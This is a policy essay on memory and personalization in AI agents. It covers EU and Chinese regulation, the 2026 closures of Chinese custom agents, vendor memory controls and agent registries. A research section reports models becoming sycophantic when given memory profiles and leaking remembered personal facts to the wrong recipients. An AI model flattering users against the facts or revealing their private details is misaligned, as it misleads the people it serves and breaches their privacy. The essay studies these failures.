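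These rights cover the data but do little to limit what an agent does with it. Nora can have the entry about the infant corrected, but the GDPR does not generally require the agent to check with her before it orders nappies based on a guess. Article 22's limits on automated decisions rarely help either, because they apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which a grocery order seldom has.

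### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act adds little about memory. It gives users no right to see what an agent remembers and no off switch.

Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This could cover an agent that frightened sick people into buying useless remedies, but it would hardly cover one that nudged Nora towards a more expensive yoghurt.

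Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Nora already knows that her agent is an AI system, so the rule would be more useful to the baker the agent phones about a birthday cake.

The Act puts heavier duties on high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants for an employer would be high-risk, while one that buys groceries would not. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks. These developer duties apply to the underlying model, which millions of people may share, and not to what an app has stored about one of them.

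The Commission also plans to update consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act. In 2025 it consulted the public on issues including dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization, all of which could be relevant to agents. Its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text, so Nora cannot rely on the act yet.

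### Does China's off switch apply to an agent?

Article 2 of the Provisions expressly covers generative algorithms, and Article 17 makes no exception for them. Read literally, Article 17 would require an off switch for any agent in China that used personal characteristics to decide what to suggest.

But the article was plainly written with feeds in mind. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, describe the Provisions as rules on pushing information to users, and give feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shopping as examples. A morning briefing that an agent sends unprompted resembles these much more than a dinner plan that Nora asked for does.

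A bigger problem is that Article 17 lets companies switch recommendations off instead of offering an untargeted version. A video app would still have search, but an agent that can't suggest anything may not be useful for anything. Its provider could claim to comply by letting Nora switch the whole agent off. She would then have to choose between an agent that uses everything it knows about her and no agent at all.

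The right to delete user tags might help her more. "Has type 2 diabetes" looks very much like a tag if the agent uses it to choose products. But agents also store whole paragraphs about their users, and it is doubtful whether a paragraph counts as a tag.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI avoid these difficulties because they apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China, whether or not those services recommend anything. Providers must promptly handle people's requests to access, copy, correct, supplement or delete their personal information, according to the English text in the legal database CYRILLA. This is close to what the GDPR offers, but the measures give people no right to turn off personalization.

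### China's rules on humanlike AI

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures add to the earlier rules on recommendation, synthetic media and generative AI without replacing them. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, call the measures the first Chinese rules to treat humanlike AI's inducement of users as the central risk.

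The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated the full text. Article 2 covers services for the public in China that use AI to simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and that provide continuing emotional interaction. This interaction includes care, companionship and emotional support through text, image, voice or video.

The same article exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as they involve no continuing emotional interaction. The exemption therefore depends on how a service behaves as well as its purpose. The rules would not cover Nora's grocery agent. But if she gave it a name and a warm personality, and talked to it every evening about living with diabetes, they might cover it even though it still ordered her groceries.

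Memory is not part of the definition, but it makes continuing emotional interaction much easier. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Science and Technology Daily (*AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, 2026) that the closures of custom agents were closely related to their long-term memory and fixed personas. Together, these can make users feel they are talking to a real person. He said the rules did not cover task agents without continuing emotional interaction.

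Article 16 contains the main duties on user data:

- Providers must protect records of users' interactions, for example through encryption and access controls.
- They may not give these records to third parties unless the law provides for it or the user has clearly agreed.
- They must let users copy and delete their chat histories and other past interaction data.
- They may not train models on sensitive personal information from these records without separate consent, unless a law or regulation allows it.

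This is more specific than the Provisions, but it is unclear whether "interaction data" includes a profile the software later wrote about the user. A company might hand over two years of chats and keep the profile. PIPL's general rights to copy and delete personal information could fill this gap.

The Measures also make providers collect more data. Article 12 requires them to ask for a user's age and, where necessary, a guardian or emergency contact. Under Article 13, they must intervene and promptly notify that contact if a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss. A provider can do this only if its software monitors very private conversations for such signs.

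Article 19 gives users a simple way to end a conversation. If someone asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the exchange to keep them there. A companion that responded to "goodbye" with a plea to stay would probably break this rule. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Article 8 forbids emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions, which could matter for any agent that both befriends its users and spends their money.

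If a provider closes the whole service, Article 20 requires it to tell users in advance, or promptly if advance notice is impossible. There is no minimum notice period, and nothing requires the provider to help users move an agent elsewhere.

The fines are the same as those in the Provisions, except that they can reach 200,000 yuan (about €25,000) if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. But the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service or add humanlike features, and again once they have a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores must check these assessments and can remove apps that break the rules.

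Article 26 also requires providers to file their algorithms under the Provisions. This shows that the CAC thinks the Provisions cover at least some agents, but it establishes only the duty to file, not whether Article 17 applies.

### The closures

Tencent removed custom agents from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June, according to *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (Song and Wen, 2026). ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced similar closures a few days later. Both apps had let users turn the general chatbot into a named assistant, tutor, role-playing character or companion with a fixed personality, as *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) explains. Each Doubao agent kept its own memory of past conversations, according to *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (ITHome, 2026).

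The terms differed a good deal. The table relies on reports of the notices from ITHome (*阿里千问：拟人化互动类智能体、用户自建智能体7月10日下线*, 2026) for Qwen and Yicai (*豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线*, 2026) for Doubao. It also includes Yuanqi, Tencent's separate platform for building agents, whose later closure Yang (2026) reported in *腾讯元器将于 11 月 9 日停止服务，所创建智能体将不再可用*.

| | Qwen | Doubao | Tencent Yuanqi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 4 July 2026 | 3 July 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
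| Closed | 10 July for humanlike and user-made agents; 15 July for the rest | 15 July | 9 November |
| What users could save | Chats and agent settings, by export, copying or screenshot | Chats and agent information, by text export or screenshot | Settings, workflows and chats, through an export tool |
| Last day to save it | The day of closure | 15 October | 9 January 2027 |
| Afterwards | Deletion in accordance with the law | No viewing or recovery in the app; handling under the privacy policy | Deletion, except for records the law requires |
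| Reason given | Upgrade and maintenance | Product adjustments | Business adjustments |

Qwen gave users who had made agents six days' notice. These users lost access to their agents five days before the Interim Measures gave users a specific right to copy their chats. Doubao's users had three months after the closure. Doubao said in its notice that users could no longer view or restore their data after 15 October, but it did not explicitly promise to delete the data. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites a report that Doubao would permanently delete everything that day.

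The exports preserved what an agent had said, but not the whole system that produced it. Ifanr's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) explains that a character's behaviour comes from several layers: its written persona, the underlying model, the memory system that picks out relevant pieces of old conversations, and the safety rules. A user could give the chat log and the persona to another company's model, but the new character might well answer differently.

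Doubao's notice pointed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, where they could create new agents. It did not offer to transfer the old ones.

### Did the new rules cause the closures?

There is good circumstantial evidence that the Interim Measures prompted the withdrawals, although none of the companies gave them as its reason. Three competitors withdrew similar features within about two weeks, and two of them chose 15 July, the day the Measures took effect, as the final date. Qwen's notice also specifically named "humanlike interactive agents", using the same Chinese term as the Measures.

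Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told Song and Wen that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. Companies did not know how much emotional interaction would bring an agent under the rules, so some preferred to stop altogether. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) also criticizes the Measures' definitions and argues that they should combine a general description with a list of examples. The economist Zhu Keli told The Beijing News (2026) that platforms could not review so many user-made agents in advance.

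The companies were under pressure from other rules too. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 agents, including some for gambling and creating fake nude images, in a campaign against AI abuses. It had also briefed nearly 100 platforms on the coming Measures, according to Yangcheng Evening News (*豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线*, 2026).

The companies may also have had a commercial motive. The industry commentator Liu Dingding suggested to Ma and Zhang that they wanted to spend less on products that made little money. Doubao had introduced paid plans in late June and was concentrating on office work. This could explain why ByteDance gave up custom agents in its main app, but it doesn't explain as well why its rivals did the same at almost the same time.

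The Measures are therefore likely the main cause, though this is not proven. They are a less convincing explanation for the end of Yuanqi, because it came four months later and also affected agents that businesses used to answer customers.

If the Measures did cause the July closures, companies went further than the rules required. They removed tutors and work assistants along with virtual partners, although Article 2 exempts tutors and work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction. Sorting millions of private conversations into emotional and practical ones would have been expensive and error-prone. Removing the whole feature was cheap for the companies, but most of the harm fell on users.

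### How users reacted

Liu, Ren and Chen's *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时* (2026) reports that some users who had spent a year or two shaping their companions tried to rebuild them in other apps. Li Linlin wept for days over losing her AI boyfriend, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). In September, users were still describing an "emotional void" to Sixth Tone (*China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026).

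Ma and Zhang report that others on the social network Weibo considered the closures a sensible way to comply with the law or run a more efficient business. Nobody seems to have surveyed users systematically, and reporters tend to look for the people who were hurt most. Some of those people may also be the ones whose dependence worried the regulators. Still, their distress shows that switching off an agent with memory can take away something a user values far more than a video feed.

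A company's financial failure, like regulation, can cause such a loss. The American company Character.AI, which had about 12 million monthly users, announced in October 2026 that it was seeking bankruptcy protection, according to Ifanr. If it finds no buyer and shuts down, users will be able to export their data, but the company has not promised that their characters can continue at another company.

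### Softer rules for agents in general

The Interim Measures leave out most agents that only carry out tasks. China has so far supplemented its general laws with guidelines and a voluntary pact for these agents.

In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on the development of AI agents. The guidelines define agents partly by their memory and their ability to make and carry out decisions. According to Ma and Zhang, users must always keep the right to know about and veto an agent's decisions. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at the industry ministry, told them that the guidelines were the first national document to distinguish users' authority from that of their agents.

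For Nora, a veto would be more useful than most of the rules on recommenders. She could reject the nappies before her agent paid for them, even if she never found out which receipt had caused the mistake. But guidelines meant to promote an industry are a weaker basis for a complaint than a regulation with penalties. A veto also helps only if the agent shows her the decision in time.

In July the Internet Society of China, an industry association, published a pact on how agents should handle personal information. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine and 27 other companies were the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The technology outlet Leiphone (2026) reports that they agreed to control risks at every stage, from collecting personal information to storing and processing it.

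The pact has impressive signatories, and a shared standard could help companies agree on how agents should handle users' emails. But the pact is self-regulation, so users whose agent stores too much about them would still have to rely on PIPL or the rules on generative AI to make the company delete the data.

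## What would switching off personalization mean for an agent?

When a video app switches personalization off, it stops using a person's data to rank videos. For an agent with memory, "off" could mean that it stops saving new memories, stops using the ones it has, or deletes them. It could also mean that the company deletes the summaries and inferences its software made from those memories, cuts the agent's access to other accounts, or undoes any training on the user's chats. These options would affect Nora's groceries in very different ways.

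### Six meanings of "off"

If the agent only stops saving new memories, it can still use its records of Nora's type 2 diabetes, her €90 budget and her sister's address. This week's order should suit her, but those records will gradually go out of date. If she develops a nut allergy and mentions it while planning one dinner, the agent can leave nuts out of that dinner and still order them the following week.

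If the agent stops using its memories, the company still holds Nora's diagnosis, but the agent plans meals as it would for a stranger. It might choose white rice and a sugary dessert, and spend €130. Nora could prevent this by typing her diagnosis and budget into every request, but she may forget, since the agent used to remember for her. She also may not notice the change, because a basket planned without her diagnosis looks much like any other, whereas she would notice at once if a video app started showing her other people's favourites.

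Deleting the memories has the same effect on Nora's meals, and she would have to tell the agent everything again if she changed her mind. In return, the company no longer keeps the entries. But it may still have the chat where she first mentioned her diabetes, and the software could write the same entry again from that.

Summaries and inferences are easy to overlook. If Nora deletes the entry about her diabetes, but a summary still mentions that she avoids sugary desserts and checks her blood glucose before breakfast, anyone who reads it could guess the diagnosis. The agent might also avoid desserts but still order white bread, which raises blood sugar quickly too. Deleting a mistaken inference, such as that an infant lives with her, can help Nora by removing the agent's reason to order nappies.

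Cutting access to Nora's email would prevent new mistakes of that kind, because the agent could no longer read her receipts. The agent would keep whatever it had already copied from them. If she also cut its access to her shop account, it could still write a shopping list but not place the order.

If the company used Nora's chats to train a model that many people share, the training made tiny changes to the numbers inside it. The only sure way to undo this is to retrain the model without her chats, which would be very expensive. Retraining would hardly affect her groceries, because the agent finds her diagnosis in its memory store.

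### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer

The table compares the controls for personal accounts, as described in late 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| Meaning of "off" | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop saving | Turn off Memory, or use a temporary chat | Pause memory, or turn it off for one chat | Turn off "Keep activity", or use a temporary chat |
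| Stop using | Turn off Memory, or choose an unpersonalized temporary chat | Pause memory, or turn it off for one chat | Turn off Memory |
| Delete memories | Delete saved memories, and separately the chats behind them | Delete topics one by one, or reset everything | Delete entries in the memory summary, and separately the chats behind them |
| Delete summaries and inferences | Correct or delete the memory summary, which may be incomplete | Delete topics; deleting a chat leaves the memories made from it | Edit or delete the available memory summary |
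| Cut access to accounts | Disconnect the app; earlier chats that used it remain | Chats that used linked finance accounts stay out of memory automatically | Disconnect the app; data already in Gemini's activity log remains |
| Undo training | No; a separate setting stops future use | No; incognito chats stay out of training | No; turning off "Keep activity" stops future use, unless the user sends feedback |

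Permanently deleting a single fact takes the most work. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the fact, then remove the fact from the memory summary, any other chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up. If a user turns Memory off and then on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

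Gemini users who want to remove a fact must similarly delete every chat containing it and disconnect the app it came from, according to Google, because Gemini might otherwise find it in whichever place remains. Anthropic says Claude users can delete individual memories only while memory is on, so someone who has paused it must first unpause it.

Companies could make deletion easier. In ChatGPT's web browser, deleting the browsing history also deletes the memories associated with it, according to OpenAI. If deleting a chat worked the same way, Nora would not have to look for her diagnosis in five places. Users can also archive a browser memory, which stops ChatGPT from referring to it without deleting it.

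Some data remains even after a user turns off memory, deletes saved data or uses an incognito chat. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and it still uses limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations when Memory is off. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* gives a default retention period of 30 days for those chats. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat. That copy is disconnected from the user's account.

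Training can also involve more than what a user typed. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* quotes Google as saying that when Gemini uses someone's emails and files to answer a prompt, Google trains models on summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from them. So Google would not train on Nora's whole inbox, but if Gemini inferred from a pharmacy's email that she has diabetes, that inference could become training data.

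### Does memory make models more agreeable?

Memory often makes models more sycophantic, meaning they agree with or flatter users when they should not. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The researchers then gave five models personal dilemmas, with and without material from each student's chats, and had another model judge whether the answers pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

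When the models had a memory profile of the student, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profiles made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, so the effect is not inevitable. Companies have since replaced all of these models, but the chats were real, which is rare in this research.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by inventing conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then testing whether a model that had known the right answer would switch to the user's. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time when it instead received notes from one of three commercial memory systems. On questions about science and medicine, the rate stayed below 4% with every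 system.

The notes did more damage than the full conversation largely because the software had saved the user's claim and dropped the assistant's correction. If Nora says that fruit juice doesn't affect her blood sugar, her agent might correct her. But if the memory system saves only her claim, the agent could order juice the next week. In the experiment, the software was much more likely to keep the correction if the user accepted it. With one system, the user's acceptance reduced switching from 42.1% to 6.9%.

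Accurate notes influenced the models just as strongly. When the user had been right and the model wrong, memory led the model to the right answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions. These models seem to rely heavily on the notes, so a wrong entry in an agent's memory is more concerning than a wrong guess in a single chat.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for sycophancy and irrelevant use of memories. The median model failed 97% of the sycophancy cases and 53% of the cases in which it should have ignored memories from another part of the user's life. These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that would cause failures and counted a case as failed if even one of three answers was bad.

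Their test of a partial off switch is more useful here. Software scored how close each memory was in meaning to the user's question and passed on only those above a threshold. At the strictest setting, irrelevant use of memories fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the models failed to properly use a helpful memory in 97% of cases, up from 20%. A filter that strict might well leave out the memory of Nora's diabetes in response to "plan next week's dinners", because the software might not score a medical fact as close enough to a request about dinner.

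### Do agents reveal remembered facts in the wrong setting?

An agent that writes to other people can reveal something its user told it for another purpose. Nora would want it to mention her diabetes when booking a restaurant, but not when asking her landlord to fix the oven. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested models for this problem in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people with an average of 147 remembered facts each, and had the models write messages on those people's behalf to recipients such as doctors, employers and landlords.

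The researchers counted a fact as leaked if a model revealed it even once in a message where it clearly did not belong. By this strict measure, the eight models leaked 15% to 69% of the facts they should sometimes have withheld. GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out more than half of the facts recipients needed.

Small risks add up when people use an agent every day. If an agent had a 1% chance of revealing Nora's diagnosis in any one message, it would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of revealing it at least once in 40 messages. In the experiment, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it attempted each task five times, the total reached 25.1%, because it revealed different facts when given the same instructions.

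Telling the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, since they tended to share either everything or nothing. They often chose the right area of a person's life but not the right details within it. GPT-5, for example, gave a financial aid office most of the financial information it needed, along with some it should not have received.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because another model decided which facts were inappropriate, although the researchers kept only the clearest cases. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also points out that much of the published dataset lacks these labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

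Better training can reduce the leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), special training cut the share of facts that a small open model leaked over 48 tasks on the same benchmark from about 26% to less than 5%. A user who doesn't trust an agent with her information today might reasonably trust a later version, but she would have no easy way to check that it leaks less.

### Is deletion complete?

Deleted information often remains in another form. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains that software uses old memories to write new ones, so one fact can spread through a memory store. In one run, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting the original message doesn't remove these copies or those in search indexes and backups. The paper also found that one version of Mem0, a popular memory system, wrote the text of deleted memories into a history table.

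In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented secrets, deleted the original records and then asked for the secrets. An agent with a small open model revealed them about two thirds of the time in response to a single question, while matching agents that had never received the secrets never produced them.

Even deleting the copies may not be enough, because a user's other remarks can reveal the deleted fact. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts in several memory systems. After the researchers deleted the user's disclosure and everything the software derived from it, they could still recover 85% to 99% of the facts from indirect evidence. A wider deletion of up to ten items per fact reduced this to 48% to 86%. For Nora, such evidence might include a question about glucose meters and a request for recipes without sugar.

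These experiments used research setups and small models, so they do not show how often deletion fails in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a user asking ChatGPT to forget a fact that reappeared in the next interaction. One example proves little about frequency, but it suggests that asking an assistant to forget is less reliable than using the settings.

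Complete deletion could also make the agent less useful. To remove every clue to Nora's diabetes, the company might have to delete most of the agent's information about her cooking. A good control would let her choose between deleting only the diagnosis and deleting everything that suggests it, and would show her which preferences the wider deletion would remove.

### How the controls do on the four tests

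The four tests for feeds were whether an off switch exists, whether users can find it, whether the setting lasts and whether other functions still work with personalization off. For the assistants, the evidence is mainly the companies' own descriptions, which is weaker than a judge's inspection of the apps.

All three assistants have an account-wide switch, a few taps into the settings, that stops them from using memories. Besides finding it, Gemini users have to understand the differences between its separate controls for Memory, the memory summary, saved activity and connected apps. Claude has a separate switch for searching past chats, so if someone paused memory and then asked about her diabetes, Claude could still find an old conversation about it.

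The account-wide switches appear to last. In March 2026, Gemini also had a switch for single chats, and Google noted that personalization would be on again in each new chat. This resembles the Facebook and Instagram feeds that the Dutch judge ordered Meta to change, but people expect a setting for one chat to end with that chat. Repeated prompts to turn personalization on could be more of a problem. In Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, one user complains about such prompts from Google.

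**Opting out of training in Gemini also turns off functions users may need.** According to Google, users who turn off "Keep activity" to keep future chats out of training lose the connection to Gmail and other Workspace apps. They also lose the remote browser that Gemini uses for some tasks, so Nora couldn't have Gemini order groceries through that browser while keeping her chats out of training. Google may need to save a record of what the agent did, but it could do so without training on it.

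Agents also need to be tested on whether they warn the user when switching memory off makes a task unsafe. If Nora pauses memory and then asks for a week of dinners, the agent could still ask about allergies and medical conditions before it fills the basket, because asking requires no stored data.

### Is a single switch the wrong tool?

One view is that memory is the service the user asked for. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes assistants that use remembered preferences to tailor help to people's needs and habits. In an example from Anthropic, a team explains once how it defines its business metrics, and Cowork then uses those definitions in every quarterly review. Nora mentioned her diabetes for much the same reason. A rule that made her agent ignore it by default would protect her from something she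 had chosen.

The opposing view is that the company running the agent may use what Nora told it for other purposes. Miranda Bogen, who used to work on AI policy at Meta, warns about the incentives behind personalized AI in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*. A note that Nora watches her spending could help an agent find cheaper bread, or help an advertiser choose the discount most likely to tempt her. Instacart was already testing advertisements in its shopping assistant by December 2026.

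Google does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements and promises to tell users clearly if this changes. But people will already have given Gemini years of information by the time any notice arrives. If models rely on their notes as heavily as they did in Bensal's results, a company could also steer purchases by adding a note that Nora likes premium brands. There is no evidence that any of the three companies has done this.

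Leaving also becomes harder over time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* argues that companies increasingly gain a lasting advantage from understanding individuals, and that this knowledge may end up locked inside their systems. The option to leave is more useful if users can take their memories with them. Claude has an experimental feature for importing and exporting memory, which should make it easier for Nora to change assistants without explaining her diet again.

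*HEAMS* (2026) provides some data on the choice between all and nothing, comparing memory systems on 729 tasks that involved sharing some personal facts and withholding others. The filtered system in the table retrieved only the memories each task required.

| Setup | Forbidden facts leaked | Tasks with a helpful answer | Tasks with a helpful answer and no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
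| All information available | 50.8% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Filtered memory | 16.7% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

People who cared only about helpfulness would choose full memory, and those who cared only about secrecy would choose none. For people who want both, the filtered system was clearly better than either, though it still failed in more than half the tasks.

The first view is therefore right that a single switch is a poor tool for everyday use, but users still need an exit. If Nora comes to distrust the company, she needs to be able to stop all use of her data and delete it, even if her meals get worse. She should not have to accept worse meals just to avoid advertising.

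### Controls by purpose, topic and task

Controls organized by purpose would let Nora allow the agent to use her diagnosis for planning meals but not for advertising or training. This fits agents better than separate settings for each app, because memory moves between apps. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* makes the same criticism of privacy rules that assume each app keeps its own data.

*How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized*, a Center for Democracy and Technology brief (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), distinguishes between personalizing an AI tool and using AI to personalize something else, such as a recommender. A grocery shop could do both with Nora's data. Its agent could use her diagnosis to choose her dinners, and its recommender could use it to decide which products to promote on the home page. A purpose control could let the shop use the diagnosis to choose dinners but not to promote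 products.

Turning off advertising and training wouldn't make Nora's meals any worse, so these uses could be off unless she agrees to them. But she couldn't easily check whether the company complied. If the agent picked an expensive yoghurt, she would find it hard to tell whether it did so for her benefit or because the brand had paid.

Controls by topic are easier to see and understand. Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of memory unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. Turning the setting off removes what Claude saved about them. But Anthropic describes a single setting for all of these subjects, so Nora would have to allow memories about her religion and politics to let Claude remember her diabetes, and then delete the entries she didn't want.

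Dividing memories by topic can also make them harder to understand. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* gives the example of a profile that names a man once and then calls him only "he". If the software files the later facts under another topic, it may lose track of who they are about. An agent that filed "she moved to Mill Street" separately from the entry about Nora's sister might send Nora's groceries there.

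With a separate control for each task, Nora's agent would use what she says about groceries only for groceries. Claude and ChatGPT both let users group chats into projects with separate memory. In Claude, the separation is only partial by default, because a project also uses the account's general memory and other chats can refer to the project's memory. Nora could change this on the project's settings page. Her agent could then consider her diagnosis when planning dinner without having access to it when writing to her landlord.

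An agent could also use only what the user has deliberately written down, which is a simple option between full memory and none. ChatGPT and Gemini both accept standing instructions. Nora could write that she has type 2 diabetes and wants to spend no more than €90 a week, and forbid the agent to infer anything else. However, ChatGPT's unpersonalized temporary chats ignore these instructions too, and as of March 2026 Gemini's switch for single chats also turned them off. A better switch would turn off only the inferences.

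All these choices take effort. Ten topics, four purposes and five tasks would produce 200 combinations, which hardly anyone would go through. Many people never find even the single switch on a video app. Users may also fail to foresee a problem, because Nora mentions her diabetes at one time and the agent writes to her landlord at another.

Companies could reduce the burden with good defaults. An agent could use a sensitive fact only for the kind of task in which the user mentioned it, and ask before using it anywhere else. It would have to ask rarely, or people would start approving every request without reading it.

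Nora already has to look at her basket before she pays, so that is a good place to show a short list of the facts that shaped it: type 2 diabetes, a €90 limit and an infant in the household. She could delete the entry about the infant in a second, without opening a settings menu. The list would have to be complete, which OpenAI does not promise for the sources shown under ChatGPT's answers.

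## Could registries, explanations, audits and risk duties work for agents?

All four tools could work for agents, but each would need to change because the same agent can store completely different memories for different users. Explanations could improve the most, since software can record which memories a model received before it filled a shopping basket. A registry would mainly help people find the company responsible for an agent. Audits and risk duties are better suited to harms that users can't see from their own accounts, such as agents choosing more expensive shopping baskets for people who rarely compare prices.

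### What would a register list?

China's algorithm registry can describe a recommender in one entry, but it is harder to decide what an entry for an agent should cover. A registry could list the model, the product or each person's copy. Suppose the company behind Nora's grocery agent rents its language model from a larger company, writes its own memory and shopping software, and changes that software every week. The same model also runs a tutoring app, and each copy of the grocery agent stores different personal information, such as Nora's diagnosis or her neighbour's nut allergy.

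A list of models would be short. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, almost all of which relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. But such a list would put the tutor and the grocery agent under one entry, even though much of what could go wrong with Nora's order depends on the agent's memory, tools and instructions.

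At the other extreme, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance", which is roughly one user's chat session. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance history. The identifier could come with a description of the system, its safety certificates and any past incidents. If an agent ordered 50 birthday cakes by mistake, the baker could use the identifier to find out whom to contact. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an identifier could also link an agent to any helper agents it creates.

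Memory complicates this proposal, and the working definition of an instance doesn't include it. If Nora's agent orders nappies in one chat and baby food in another, the two sessions have different identifiers, even though the same mistaken entry about an infant in its memory caused both orders. A permanent identifier for her memory store would connect them, but a shop could use it to recognize her on every visit. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different information to different parties. A shop might learn which company runs the agent, while only an authority could learn who its user is. They acknowledge that anyone who obtains a user's identity could still pass it on.

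China has started issuing identity codes to AI agents under a set of national standards released in June, which Cao (2026) reported on in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. A registration provider verifies an agent, then gives it a unique code that the provider can later suspend or revoke, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”* (2026). By late July, providers had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries, according to Yicai. The standards are only guidance, but SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the authorities plan to make the part on identity codes mandatory after a trial. It is unclear from the ministry's explanation whether Nora's copy would need its own code or could share one with every other copy of the product.

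*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a technical directory in which agents can look each other up and check each other's certificates. Nora's agent could use it to confirm that it was dealing with the real shop, but she still wouldn't learn whether the shop had paid to have its products chosen.

| Scheme | What gets an entry | Main use | What Nora still would not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance identifiers | Roughly one chat session | Tracing an incident | Whether an old memory caused it |
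| China's identity codes | One agent | Checking identity and responsibility | How the agent uses her memories |
| Agent directory | An agent that others may contact | Finding and verifying agents | Who pays the company behind it |
| AI Agent Index | A prominent product | Comparing what developers publish | Anything the developer keeps private |

The Index is the closest of these to a public register that a consumer could read, but developers have left large gaps in it. Staufer and colleagues searched public sources to fill in 45 fields about each agent. They found nothing for 17% of all fields and 56% of safety fields (135 of 240). Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed a safety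 evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them.

A company with an empty field may still have tested its agent, since the researchers relied on public documents and did not test the agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that transparency about the underlying models declined in 2025, after improving the year before. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough.

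A compulsory register would probably work best with one entry per product. The entry would name the underlying model and state what the agent remembers, which accounts it can read, whether it can spend money and who pays the company. The company would update the entry when one of these facts changed, not after every weekly release. It would also keep a dated record of its software versions, so that an investigator could tell which version filled Nora's basket on a particular day.

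*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly separates information about one user's agent from information about the system behind it. Nora's copy would still need an identifier, but not every website would need to see it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet, from local ones, which work only within one organization's systems. The product could have a global identifier, and her copy could have a local one that the company would look up if something went wrong.

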